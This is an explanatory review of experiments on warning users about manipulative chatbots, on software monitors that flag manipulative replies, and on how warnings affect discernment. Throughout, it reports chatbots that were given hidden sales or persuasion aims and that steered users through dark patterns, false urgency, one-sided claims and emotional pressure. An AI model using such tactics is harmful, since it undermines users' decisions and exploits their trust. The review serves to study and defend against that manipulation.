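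### Does it help to make people stop and respond?

Earlier research gave good reasons to expect that warnings would reduce a conversation's influence, though the evidence was mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review experiments in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI recommendations more reliably than explanations did. In research on computer security, people were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision when the interface temporarily blocked a risky action. But in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations.

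Most of the successes involved single decisions, whereas AI Watchdog's users were in the middle of a long conversation. Going by the software's average error rates, people in the just-in-time groups would have seen about 13 alerts in 28 replies, including about four on replies that were not supposed to contain a dark pattern. Typing a response to an alert on nearly every second reply would be tiresome, and users could dismiss each alert by typing a single letter. The typing requirement would not have made people think about the warnings once they had stopped reading them.

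Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest instead that writing a response may have used up attention that people needed for judging the chatbot's reply. They also suggest that people asked to reflect on a choice may end up justifying it. They didn't measure attention or effort, so these explanations remain guesses. The writing exercise before the conversation had no visible effect either, since the two briefing groups complied at almost the same rate. This result counts slightly against the theory of inoculation, but the groups were so small that a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

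For a decision like Maya's, one compulsory pause might work better than 13. An app could let her read the chatbot's replies without interruption, then ask her to write down the fund's fees and its worst year before she moves her money. That would be closer to the single decisions in which cognitive forcing has helped, but none of these experiments tested this approach.

### Before, during or after the conversation

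A warning before a conversation may work nearly as well as one during it, even though a warning during it can point to an example in front of the user. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some people a short general warning before a chatbot argued with them about politics. They told people that AI systems can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

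Pooling the same results without converting them to percentages gives a modest reduction of 2.1 points out of 100. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. The two methods presumably give different results because they weight topics on which the chatbot had little influence to begin with differently.

In the second experiment, one group read only the general warning, while another also learned which side the chatbot had been instructed to argue for. The warnings reduced attitude change by 3.2 and 3.5 points respectively, and the difference was not significant. This counts against the idea that a disclosure has to be specific to work. But both estimates are imprecise, and each reduction could be nearly zero or close to 7 points. The general warning was also more informative than a label saying "AI", because people learned from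 it that the chatbot might have motives and might leave things out.

If a paragraph shown once can have an effect this large, DISARM's opening notice may account for a good part of its effect. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Orchinik and Rand used political questions on which most people had a view to defend, and their chatbots argued a case without a hidden aim. The obvious next experiment is to give some DISARM users only the notice.

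Keeping a general warning on the screen does not necessarily make it more effective. The banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested stayed above the chat for all eight turns without clearly changing how people saw their disputes. They did slightly reduce how much people wanted to use the chatbot again, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, so a banner might make someone return for flattery less often even if it does little during the conversation. The subject may also matter, because people have more reason to argue with a chatbot that contradicts them than with one that tells them they were right all along.

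At the end of the DISARM experiment, all participants learned about the chatbot's hidden aim. Among those who had used the ordinary chat window, this reduced the average intention to act on the advice from 4.2 to 3.6 out of 7, still above the 3.2 that DISARM users had reported before their own debriefing. Warning people after a conversation may therefore help less than warning them during it, although DISARM users had also received far more information than one closing statement.

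When a warning appears during a conversation also matters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings that interrupted another task but paid more attention to the same warnings at a quieter moment. DISARM's delay, which gives people time to finish reading, is consistent with this finding. Of these experiments, only AI Watchdog directly compared warnings before and during a conversation. Its dismissable warning did 6 points better than the plain briefing, but the difference could have been due to chance.

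### Noticing the influence and following it anyway

The AI Watchdog experiment also seems to show that people can resist influence without recognising it. Overall, 80% of participants flagged no slanted replies. People who saw the dismissable warning complied less than those with no help, but flagged replies at almost the same rate (4.3% and 3.7%). Afterwards, they rated dark patterns as slightly less present in the conversation (3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.5), though this difference could be due to chance.

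Flagging was a poor measure of recognition in the groups that had warnings, though, because users had little reason to report a problem that the dog had just barked at and named. The group that had to respond to each warning flagged the fewest replies, possibly because they had already dealt with each one. The low rating for dark patterns is harder to explain, since these people had seen about 13 alerts that named such patterns. They may not have agreed with the dog, or may not have connected its alerts with the term in the questionnaire.

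If they didn't believe the alerts, something else must have changed their choices. A bark interrupts people and a question makes them look again, and either might stop someone from accepting a suggestion out of habit. Researchers could test this by having the dog bark at random. If compliance fell just as much, the benefit would come from the pause and not from the label naming the tactic.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues see further signs of a split between noticing influence and resisting it. People who were better at spotting misinformation flagged more slanted replies (r = 0.19) but did not comply significantly less (r = −0.07). This has the same weakness as the comparison between warnings, because it is hard to tell two correlations of that size apart with 150 people. They also note that people flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories most often (14%) but still accepted 73% of the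 suggestions that came with them. By comparison, people followed the chatbot's favourite brand only 29% of the time. But the brand questions offered two named options, while most of the others asked for a yes or no, so the difference may come from the question format.

A shopping experiment provides better evidence for the opposite case, in which people recognise the influence but don't resist it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in the UK choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. Each person first spent ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to favour one of the books, chosen at random, without lying.

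About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the chatbot had steered them in the opposite direction. Afterwards, 61% correctly said that the chatbot had been trying to influence them, and nearly all of them also knew which book it had favoured. The participants who noticed were still significantly more likely to choose that book. The steering seemed to work somewhat better on those who had not noticed it, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09).

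These participants also received a warning of sorts. To avoid deceiving anyone, Werner and colleagues explained in the instructions that the chatbot acted for a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The chatbot remained effective despite this disclosure, which was much like telling Maya that the app earns more from some products without naming them.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that recognition is useless. The question about influence came after the choice and offered a £2 bonus for correct answers, so some people may have recognized the steering only when asked, too late to affect their choice. Others may have noticed it in time but not minded, because the choice was hypothetical and the books were similar in price and rating.

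How many people recognise steering also depends on how researchers ask. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22% of the people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot without labels reported any bias, although it had changed far more of their choices. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it had promoted. Werner and colleagues offered only two books and mentioned the seller's preferences in advance, so their higher figure of 61% is unsurprising.

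Recognition and resistance can also improve together. Users in the DISARM experiment considered the advice more biased and moved less towards the chatbot's position. This doesn't prove that recognition caused the resistance, but it makes a general split between them seem less likely. Recognition seems most likely to help when it comes before the decision, when the user has a reason to resist, and when she can think of something to do about the influence. The choice between two Murakami novels met few of those conditions. Maya's decision would meet them if she received the warning, with instructions on what to check, before she opened the account.

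A warning that changed Maya's choice without her understanding why would raise a different problem. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor commenting on a chatbot's replies is a second layer of persuasion, and that someone with other interests could use it to steer people. If Maya avoids the fund only because a cartoon dog barked, she has followed another influence without examining it. She can ask for the missing information and decide for herself if the dog points out that the chatbot gave no figure for the fund's fees.

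## Can software recognise manipulation in a live conversation?

AI Watchdog's dog barked when software classified a reply as a dark pattern. DISARM didn't need such software because it had access to its chatbot's choice of tactics, but a tool monitoring another company's chatbot would have only the text of the conversation. Detectors working from text alone do fairly well with obvious, narrowly defined patterns but much worse with subtle ones, which people also disagree about.

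### What a detector has to work out

A detector can identify the chatbot's statement that the current terms end on Friday as a deadline from its wording. To classify it as manipulative, the detector also needs information about why the chatbot mentioned the deadline and whether that purpose goes against Maya's interests. An honest adviser ought to tell her about the deadline if it is real and the fund suits her, but the same words are manipulative if the company made up the date to hurry her. The answer depends on the fund's paperwork, the company's instructions and Maya's finances, none of which is in the sentence.

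The PUPPET taxonomy in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) separates identifying manipulation from judging whether the influence is wrong. The first depends on how well the influence is hidden, whether it exploits a weakness in someone's judgment, and how closely it targets that person. Whether the influence is wrong depends on who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether she can reverse what she does, and how much power the other side has over her. An influence can count as manipulation without having every feature.

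PUPPET also includes the list of 17 tactics that DISARM borrowed. Its example of an appeal to authority is a claim that leading Harvard researchers have found an approach most effective, and one of its examples of framing is "You'll save a lot of money". Either statement could be true and useful. Matching a reply to the list therefore identifies a possible tactic, but not the chatbot's aim or the user's interests.

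### Do people agree about what is manipulative?

Developers usually test a detector against labels that people have given to the same text. If those people disagree, it is unclear what a correct answer would be. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the fact that two people labelling at random will sometimes agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

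To check their scripted chatbot, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had two of their team read 150 of its replies and judge whether each contained a dark pattern, without knowing which were supposed to. The two readers gave the same answer for 90.7% of the replies. Each found a dark pattern in 47 of them, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. Kappa adjusts for this chance agreement, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (0.907 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57), or 0.78.

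Smith and colleagues had much less success when they tried to build a text-only detector for DISARM. Two of them labelled 100 replies, and the kappas for their agreement ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. Kappa between the researchers and a language model doing the same job was 0.010 to 0.106, barely better than chance.

Agreement varies even more widely across other collections of labelled conversations. In *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), students labelled 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. In *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote conversations between a chatbot and an imaginary user, and seven people reviewed 553 of them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), raters looked only at how companion chatbots replied when users said goodbye.

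| What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Farewell replies in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | 0.91 to 1 |
| Whether AI Watchdog's scripted replies contained a dark pattern | 0.78 |
| Whether a ChatbotManip conversation was manipulative | 0.61 |
| Whether a MentalManip dialogue was manipulative | 0.60 |
| Which tactic a reply used, in the study by Shen and colleagues | 0.47 |
| Replies in DISARM's pilot | 0.35 to 0.49 |
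| Whether a ChatbotManip conversation used a particular tactic | 0.17 to 0.59 |

Some of these figures are kappas and others are alphas, a similar measure, so small differences between them mean little. But people clearly agree more when they look for something narrow, such as a chatbot making a user feel guilty for leaving.

AI Watchdog's patterns were also unusually easy to spot. They came from five of the six categories in *DarkBench* (2025), a test that uses 660 prompts to provoke dark patterns in language models. For brand bias, the script had the chatbot describe one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in "exactly one plain sentence". The detector's instructions nearly matched the script, since they were to look for several sentences about one option and one about the other. The coders had more trouble with "sneaking", where the chatbot slips in a topic that the user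 never raised. One coder recognised it in only five of the eight replies scripted to contain it, and the other in seven. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, had made their chatbot subtler after interviewees found it too blatant.

### How well detectors perform

Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose their detector by testing nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on 90 replies each. Llama-3.3-70B did best, matching the script 92% of the time. Another model caught every scripted pattern, but only because it flagged 84 of the 90 replies. In the experiment itself, Llama's agreement with the script fell to about 80%.

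*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) tested SHIELD, a set of instructions for a language model to watch for problems such as a companion chatbot encouraging emotional dependence or discouraging users from seeing friends. The researchers put 100 invented prompts to five chatbots, and a researcher with clinical experience judged 64 of the 498 replies to be inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of these and wrongly flagged 22 others.

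| Detector | Problem replies caught | Other replies wrongly flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watchdog, when choosing a model | 93% | 8% | 85% |
| AI Watchdog, during the experiment | 87% | 25% | 66% |
| SHIELD | 59% | 5% | 63% |

AI Watchdog's figures depend on its script, which the chatbot didn't always follow. Those departures explain only a little of the decline, because the human coders found dark patterns in just 2% of the replies meant to be neutral. Picking the best of nine models on a small test also tends to overstate how well that model performs. SHIELD judged only one exchange at a time, whereas emotional dependence can develop over weeks.

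A high accuracy score can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on the film dialogues where all three labellers agreed, it was right 66% of the time, but calling every dialogue manipulative would have been right about 69% of the time. A smaller model that they trained on the dataset reached 77%. Newer models may do better, but on ChatbotManip even Gemini 2.5 Pro did only about as well as a small specialised model. Contro and colleagues considered neither reliable enough for real-world monitoring.

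Film characters also manipulate each other more dramatically than most people do. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses dialogue from reality television instead, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) uses 5,000 dialogues from web videos. Both datasets are more natural, but they still consist of people talking to each other rather than to an AI.

Detectors may be more useful if they look for something less contentious than manipulation. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandao (2025) tried to distinguish product recommendations that users had asked for from those they had not. On 630 simulated conversations, GPT-4 was right 86% of the time and a much smaller model 79%. A model that small might run on Maya's phone, so she wouldn't have to send her conversations about money to another company.

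### When most replies are honest

If manipulation is rare, even a good detector will produce more false alarms than correct ones. For example, if 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are manipulative, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest replies will produce 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 18 | 2 | 20 |
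| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags (27%) are right. The detector's overall accuracy is about 95%, lower than the 98% that a detector would score by never flagging anything. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with false positives while assembling their dataset. They checked 1,378 film dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative and agreed with it on only 464 (34%).

A designer can set the detector to flag a reply only when the evidence is stronger. Suppose the invented detector then caught 60% of manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest ones. It would produce 12 correct flags and about 5 false ones, so users could usually trust a flag, but it would miss 8 of the 20 manipulative replies. Ben-Zion and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they shortened SHIELD's instructions. Wrongful interventions fell from 4.6% of replies to 2.4%, but the share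 of inappropriate replies that SHIELD caught also fell, from about 60% to 30%.

In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) had a language model judge each message five times for signs that the user was forming a one-sided emotional attachment to the chatbot. Ten of their 30 invented dialogues showed such an attachment, ten contained only flattery, and ten had neither. Requiring all five votes for attachment identified exactly the right ten dialogues. Requiring only a majority also flagged six of the flattery dialogues by mistake, and requiring only one vote flagged nine of those and three of the neutral ones. The perfect result is less impressive than it seems because Claude both wrote the dialogues and judged them. Repeated voting also takes about ten times the processing of an ordinary chatbot.

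The right threshold depends on what a flag does, since a small tag that users can ignore can be wrong more often than a notice that interrupts them. A tool could also wait for several flags before interrupting. If the invented detector's errors were independent, an honest chatbot would receive at least one false flag in about 30% of seven-reply conversations, but three or more in only about 0.4%. If five of the seven replies were manipulative, as in Maya's conversation summary, the detector would raise at least three flags about 99% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a detector that wrongly flags one honest mention of a deadline will probably flag the next. Waiting also gives the chatbot more time to persuade Maya.

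Another option is to run the detector only when manipulation is likely. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 37.4% of replies to users saying goodbye were manipulative across five companion apps. The rate ranged from 13.5% to 59% among those apps, and a sixth app produced no manipulative replies. At the 37.4% rate, more than 90% of the invented detector's flags would be right. For Maya, the detector might check replies only after the chatbot has named a product.

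### Detecting a tactic and predicting its effect

Even a detector that identified every tactic would not show how far the user's opinion had moved. Shen and colleagues studied the connection between tactics and changes in opinion with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, a beneficial one or none, and it either did or did not tailor its replies to the person, which made six conditions.

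Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, counting movement in either direction. This figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 15.3-point shift among people who used DISARM's chatbot without the warnings. By a rough calculation from the effect size Shen and colleagues published, the net movement was only about 3 points, partly because the chatbots had opposing aims. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief.

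Shen and colleagues then applied scoring instructions from earlier detection projects to every conversation. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated reliably with the size of the belief change, and the correlation was weak (0.14). For the MentalManip instructions, it was −0.02. The detectors may still have found the tactics. Honest arguments change beliefs too, and ratings drift for other reasons, so even a flawless tactic detector might do badly on this test. But a count of flags is a poor guide to how much a conversation has influenced someone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine experiments with 10,101 people, also reports that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict their success.

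Asking models to predict the belief change directly worked better. Four models received the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding details of the person's background and personality didn't consistently help.

The predictions were less useful than these correlations suggest. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was off by an average of 14.3 points. That is only slightly better than the 15.7 points, equal to the average change, that it would have been off by if it had predicted that nobody would change their mind. Llama-3.1-70B was off by 16.6, which is worse than predicting no change. Some of the correlation may also come from the first rating, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. A tool needs that rating from the user anyway, so it might as well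 ask for the second one too.

### What the conversation leaves out

When the chatbot tells Maya that the fund rose 31% last year, a detector will find a true statement with no flattery or pressure. The statement is misleading because it leaves out the fund's fees and its worst year. A detector could use a checklist to flag that the chatbot never mentioned fees, since any fair discussion of a fund would include them. It would need outside information to determine whether the fees were high or last year was unusual.

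AI Watchdog's hotel choice had the same problem. The detector could pick up that the chatbot was much more enthusiastic about one hotel, but only the Google listings showed that this hotel was the worse one. If it had been the better one, the enthusiasm might have been deserved.

Some users already look for evidence outside the conversation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions about flattery from ChatGPT. People compared its answers with those of other chatbots, search engines and books. They also proposed bad ideas to see whether it would object, reworded their questions, or pretended to be someone else. A monitoring tool could similarly ask the money-advice chatbot Maya's question again, posing as a customer who needs the money next month. If the chatbot still recommended the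 high-risk fund, that would be better evidence of steering than anything in Maya's own conversation.

It still wouldn't reveal why the chatbot favours the fund. A chatbot instructed to earn a commission and one that picked up a preference in training could write identical replies. The commission is recorded in an agreement between companies, which no analysis of the replies can recover. Unless the app's owner or someone else with access to the agreement discloses it, an independent monitor can show Maya only that the chatbot keeps recommending one fund and has not mentioned its fees.

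## Do warnings make people more discerning or only more suspicious?

A monitor could flag the right replies and still leave Maya worse off if its flags also made her distrust the honest ones. The DISARM and AI Watchdog experiments can't rule this out because neither included an honest chatbot. Researchers who study false news have measured this side effect for longer. Their results suggest that labeling a particular false story usually does more good than harm, but that general warnings can also lower belief in true stories.

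### Telling discernment from suspicion

Discernment is the ability to resist manipulative content while still accepting honest content. Psychologists measure it with signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft never misses one but also reports a lot of static. The theory therefore measures how well someone can tell two things apart (sensitivity, or d-prime) separately from how readily they give one answer rather than the other (response bias). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple accuracy scores often fail to separate the two.

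Suppose that people reject 30% of a chatbot's manipulative replies and 10% of its honest ones. A warning then raises these figures to 60% and 40%. To calculate d-prime, we convert each percentage to a z-score, its position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and anything lower becomes negative:

d-prime = z(manipulative replies rejected) − z(honest replies rejected)

Without the warning, the difference between the two z-scores is −0.524 − (−1.282), or 0.76. With the warning, it is 0.253 − (−0.253), or 0.51. Response bias is the average of the two z-scores with its sign reversed, so a positive number means people lean towards accepting replies.

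| | Manipulative replies rejected | Honest replies rejected | d-prime | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Warning that spreads suspicion | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Warning that improves discernment | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

In an experiment with only manipulative replies, both warnings would double resistance. But the first warning made people slightly worse at telling manipulative replies from honest ones. Given a random reply of each kind, they would find the manipulative one more suspicious about 70% of the time without the warning and 64% of the time with it, compared with 50% by guessing.

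The simpler method of subtracting one percentage from the other gives 20 points both before and after the warning. Philip Higham and his co-authors criticise a similar method, in which researchers subtract the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. The result depends partly on how people use the rating scale, so it can suggest an improvement in discernment that didn't happen. But d-prime assumes that suspicion of honest and manipulative replies follows two bell curves of equal width, and the fall from 0.76 to 0.51 depends on that assumption. Higham and his co-authors recommend plotting how many good and bad items people reject at every level of strictness and measuring the area under the curve, which requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no answers.

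More suspicion can help when many replies are manipulative, or when accepting a manipulative reply costs more than rejecting an honest one. If only 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are manipulative, the first warning would lead people to reject 6 more manipulative replies and 294 more honest ones, which is a bad trade. But a chatbot instructed to sell a fund will produce a much higher share of manipulative replies. Maya could also lose a large part of her £8,000 by accepting one bad reply about the fund, but only some interest by rejecting an honest one about her savings account. A warning that only made her more suspicious might leave her better off, but it wouldn't have helped her judge what the chatbot told her.

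### Labels on false news

*Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviewed research on labels shown alongside false posts and concluded that they reduce both belief and sharing. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 people and found that labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers, labels reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%.

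These are good results for such a simple measure, but the conditions were favourable because the experimenters labelled a high proportion of the false posts. The results also cover only false posts, and to judge discernment we need to know how belief in true posts changed too.

In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) showed Americans six false political headlines and three true ones, laid out as they would appear on Facebook. Some of the 2,994 participants first read a general warning about misleading articles, with tips for spotting them. Some saw particular headlines tagged "Disputed" or "Rated false". The general warning modestly lowered belief in the false headlines, but it also lowered belief in the true ones. The tags lowered belief in the headlines they marked somewhat more than the general warning did, and had no detectable effect on belief in the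 others. "Rated false" lowered belief more than "Disputed". Neither tag measurably reduced people's willingness to share the headlines.

In a chat, the general warning would be a banner telling Maya that the assistant may try to manipulate her, and the tags would be influence flags. The headline results favour flags over a banner, but a "Rated false" tag means someone has checked the story and found it untrue, whereas a "social pressure" flag only names the persuasion method used in a reply. A flag based on Barnhill's approach, telling Maya that the chatbot gave no source for its claim about other savers, would probably be closer to "Rated false".

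The side effects looked worse in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024). In its experiments, 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw social media posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage about misinformation, then rated several true and false claims. In the US, fact-checks that focused on who had made a false claim lowered belief in false claims about three times as much as belief in true ones (0.35 points against 0.11). News coverage that stressed the threat of misinformation without putting it in context lowered the two almost equally (0.14 and 0.13). Only the fact-checks improved discernment in the US. None of the interventions improved it in Poland, where the alarming news coverage made it worse, and none of the effects in Hong Kong were statistically significant.

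Hoes and colleagues calculated discernment by subtraction, a method that Higham and colleagues distrust, so the smaller differences deserve some caution. Their broader argument doesn't depend on that method. Most of the news that people see is reliable, so a small increase in general scepticism can do more harm than a larger fall in false beliefs does good. *How online misinformation works* (2025) cites a finding by Pfänder and Altay that people already mistake true content for false more often than the reverse, an error that more general suspicion would make more common.

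Who issues a warning may also matter. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed, but in an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, labels from fact-checkers did more than labels from an AI to deter people from sharing false stories. Influence flags usually come from software, so users may give them less weight than warnings from a human fact-checker.

### What people infer from a missing label

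Because fact-checkers can't examine every false story, *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested how labeling some stories affects belief in the rest. In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the twelve false headlines. The tags modestly reduced belief in those six. But the group that saw tags believed the untagged headlines, both true and false, slightly more than the group that saw none.

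Even careful readers can infer that a reply without a flag is more trustworthy. Suppose Maya thinks that 20% of her chatbot's replies are manipulative, and that her monitoring tool catches 60% of those without ever flagging an honest one. When a reply has no flag, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it is manipulative from 20% to about 9%. If the tool really catches only 10%, the right figure is about 18%. She is right to lower her estimate in both cases, and goes wrong only if she overestimates how much the tool catches. Pennycook and colleagues built a more general model of this inference, in which a reader has beliefs about how likely fact-checkers are to have checked a headline and how often they make mistakes. In this model, a headline without a warning always gains some credibility.

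The gain in belief for untagged headlines may be small. 1Cademy's *The implied truth effect*, an anonymous set of study notes, puts it at almost a third of the size of the warning's own effect. If that is right, and the gain stayed the same however many headlines had tags, tagging fewer than about a quarter of false headlines would increase total belief in them. In practice, the gain would probably shrink as tags became rarer. The same inference from a missing tag has the benefit of making true headlines more believable. Clayton and colleagues found no effect on untagged headlines, but they had only 400 to 470 people in each group and could have missed a small one.

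In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would share. People were again more willing to share untagged headlines when some false ones were marked "FALSE". When the researchers also marked some true headlines "TRUE", the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because readers could now tell that nobody had checked the untagged headlines.

That solution is harder to apply to a chatbot. If the tool flagged the Friday deadline but left the fund's 31% rise unmarked, Maya might assume the tool had approved the figure. A green tick would make this worse, because the figure is true and misleads her only because of what the chatbot leaves out. A safer note would list what the tool had and had not checked, such as "No pressure tactics found. Fees and past losses not checked."

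A flag in a chat could also have the opposite effect and make users trust the unflagged replies less. The headlines in these experiments came from many outlets, so seeing a false one gave readers little reason to doubt the next. A chatbot's replies all come from the same system, and Maya could reasonably trust all of them less after seeing one invented deadline. DISARM users did trust their chatbot less overall. The next experiment would probably be most useful if it measured whether flags on some replies make users trust the unflagged ones more or less. It would need to include both honest and manipulative replies without flags.

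### Does training help people judge, or only spot tactics?

Inoculation, or prebunking, might improve discernment more than a warning does. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Games and videos that taught people to spot manipulation techniques made them better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more likely to reject news in general.

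That result answered an earlier challenge. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Tom Stafford writes that in 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed earlier inoculation experiments using signal detection theory. They found that after the training, people called more stories false, whether the stories were true or not. The training had changed their response bias (how readily they called any story false) but not their sensitivity (how well they could tell true stories from false ones).

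Stafford finds the larger analysis persuasive but worries that all 33 experiments came from the extended research group that promotes inoculation. If they shared a flaw, such as false stories that were unrealistically easy to spot, combining them would not remove it. He also cites Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation only increases suspicion. Their study is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they tested fact-checks, tips and news coverage rather than the games and videos in the 33 experiments.

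Another group of experiments raises a concern about influence flags in particular. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) showed people headlines based on real examples of true and false news, and separately varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. Across five studies with 7,286 people, a training video on emotional manipulation helped people recognise it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

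This makes sense if emotional wording is a poor guide to truth. People who learn to notice it will also notice it in true stories, and they still have to work out whether a story is true. The video did improve discernment when the researchers paired it with a prompt that drew attention to accuracy, and the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines.

For Maya, the equivalent of an accuracy prompt might be a line under the flag asking whether the claim about the fund would still be a good reason to buy without the pressure. Without that line, someone who reads "false urgency" might dismiss the whole reply, including anything useful in it. No experiment has tested this in a chat, where asking about accuracy may help less because much of what persuades people is accurate but one-sided.

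### Disclaimers and fact-checking buttons

Most chatbots already show a disclaimer that their answers may be wrong. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that these disclaimers can backfire by making an AI system seem honest about its limits. Todkar had 52 people rate short passages of advice on money, health and AI, with a small disclaimer, a bold one, a banner or none. One respondent felt more confident in what the AI wrote because the disclaimer suggested that it knew its limits.

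A few comments like this show that some people react this way, but not that the reaction is common. Todkar found that the disclaimer's placement had no significant effect on how much people felt it had influenced them. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw the bold version, so the question can't have been a good measure of influence. It also isn't obvious that people should have trusted the passages less, since they contained neutral, general guidance. The idea is still plausible, because a disclosure sometimes had a similar effect in the earlier blogging experiment.

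Giving people a way to check a claim looks more promising than warning them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people a supposed AI health assistant. Each person submitted one prompt and received incorrect information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Some saw a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could choose whether to use it, while the rest had to use it before continuing.

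The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the button clicked it. They may already have been more doubtful, so comparing them with everyone else could overstate the button's effect. It would be fairer to compare everyone who had the button, whether or not they clicked it, with everyone who did not have it.

Because the chatbot always gave wrong answers, the experiment can't separate discernment from suspicion. But a check on the evidence has an advantage over a warning because it can also confirm what the chatbot said. If Maya's chatbot truthfully told her that her savings account paid less than inflation, a button that confirmed this would give her a reason to believe it. An icon that always shows the same caution wouldn't help her distinguish that reply from the one about the fund.

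### When the monitor is wrong

*Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a monitor on a mixture of true and false claims. Its 34 participants, all university staff or students, watched short videos on subjects such as health and technology. For half of the videos, they wore a smartwatch that buzzed at false claims and briefly explained what was wrong with them. The researchers simulated the fact-checking by programming the alerts in advance, including some deliberate errors, and did not tell participants how accurate the watch was.

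| Average belief, out of 7 | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, without the watch | about 3.6 | 3.9 |
| False claims, with the watch | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| True claims, without the watch | about 4 | about 5 |
| True claims, with the watch | about 3.8 | about 5 |

With the watch, belief in false claims fell, while belief in true claims rose about as much as without it. A designer would want this pattern, and participants did not report that the task took more mental effort. Like the more successful news labels, the watch identified a specific claim and gave a reason.

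When the watch wrongly buzzed at a true claim, belief in that claim fell by about a point, whereas belief in true claims without a buzz rose by about a point and a half. When it failed to buzz at a false claim, belief barely changed. A mistaken alert may therefore have moved people further from the truth than a correct one moved them towards it. These estimates are rough because there were only 31 mistaken alerts and 14 missed ones, on very few clips, and 14 missed alerts are too few to rule out an implied truth effect.

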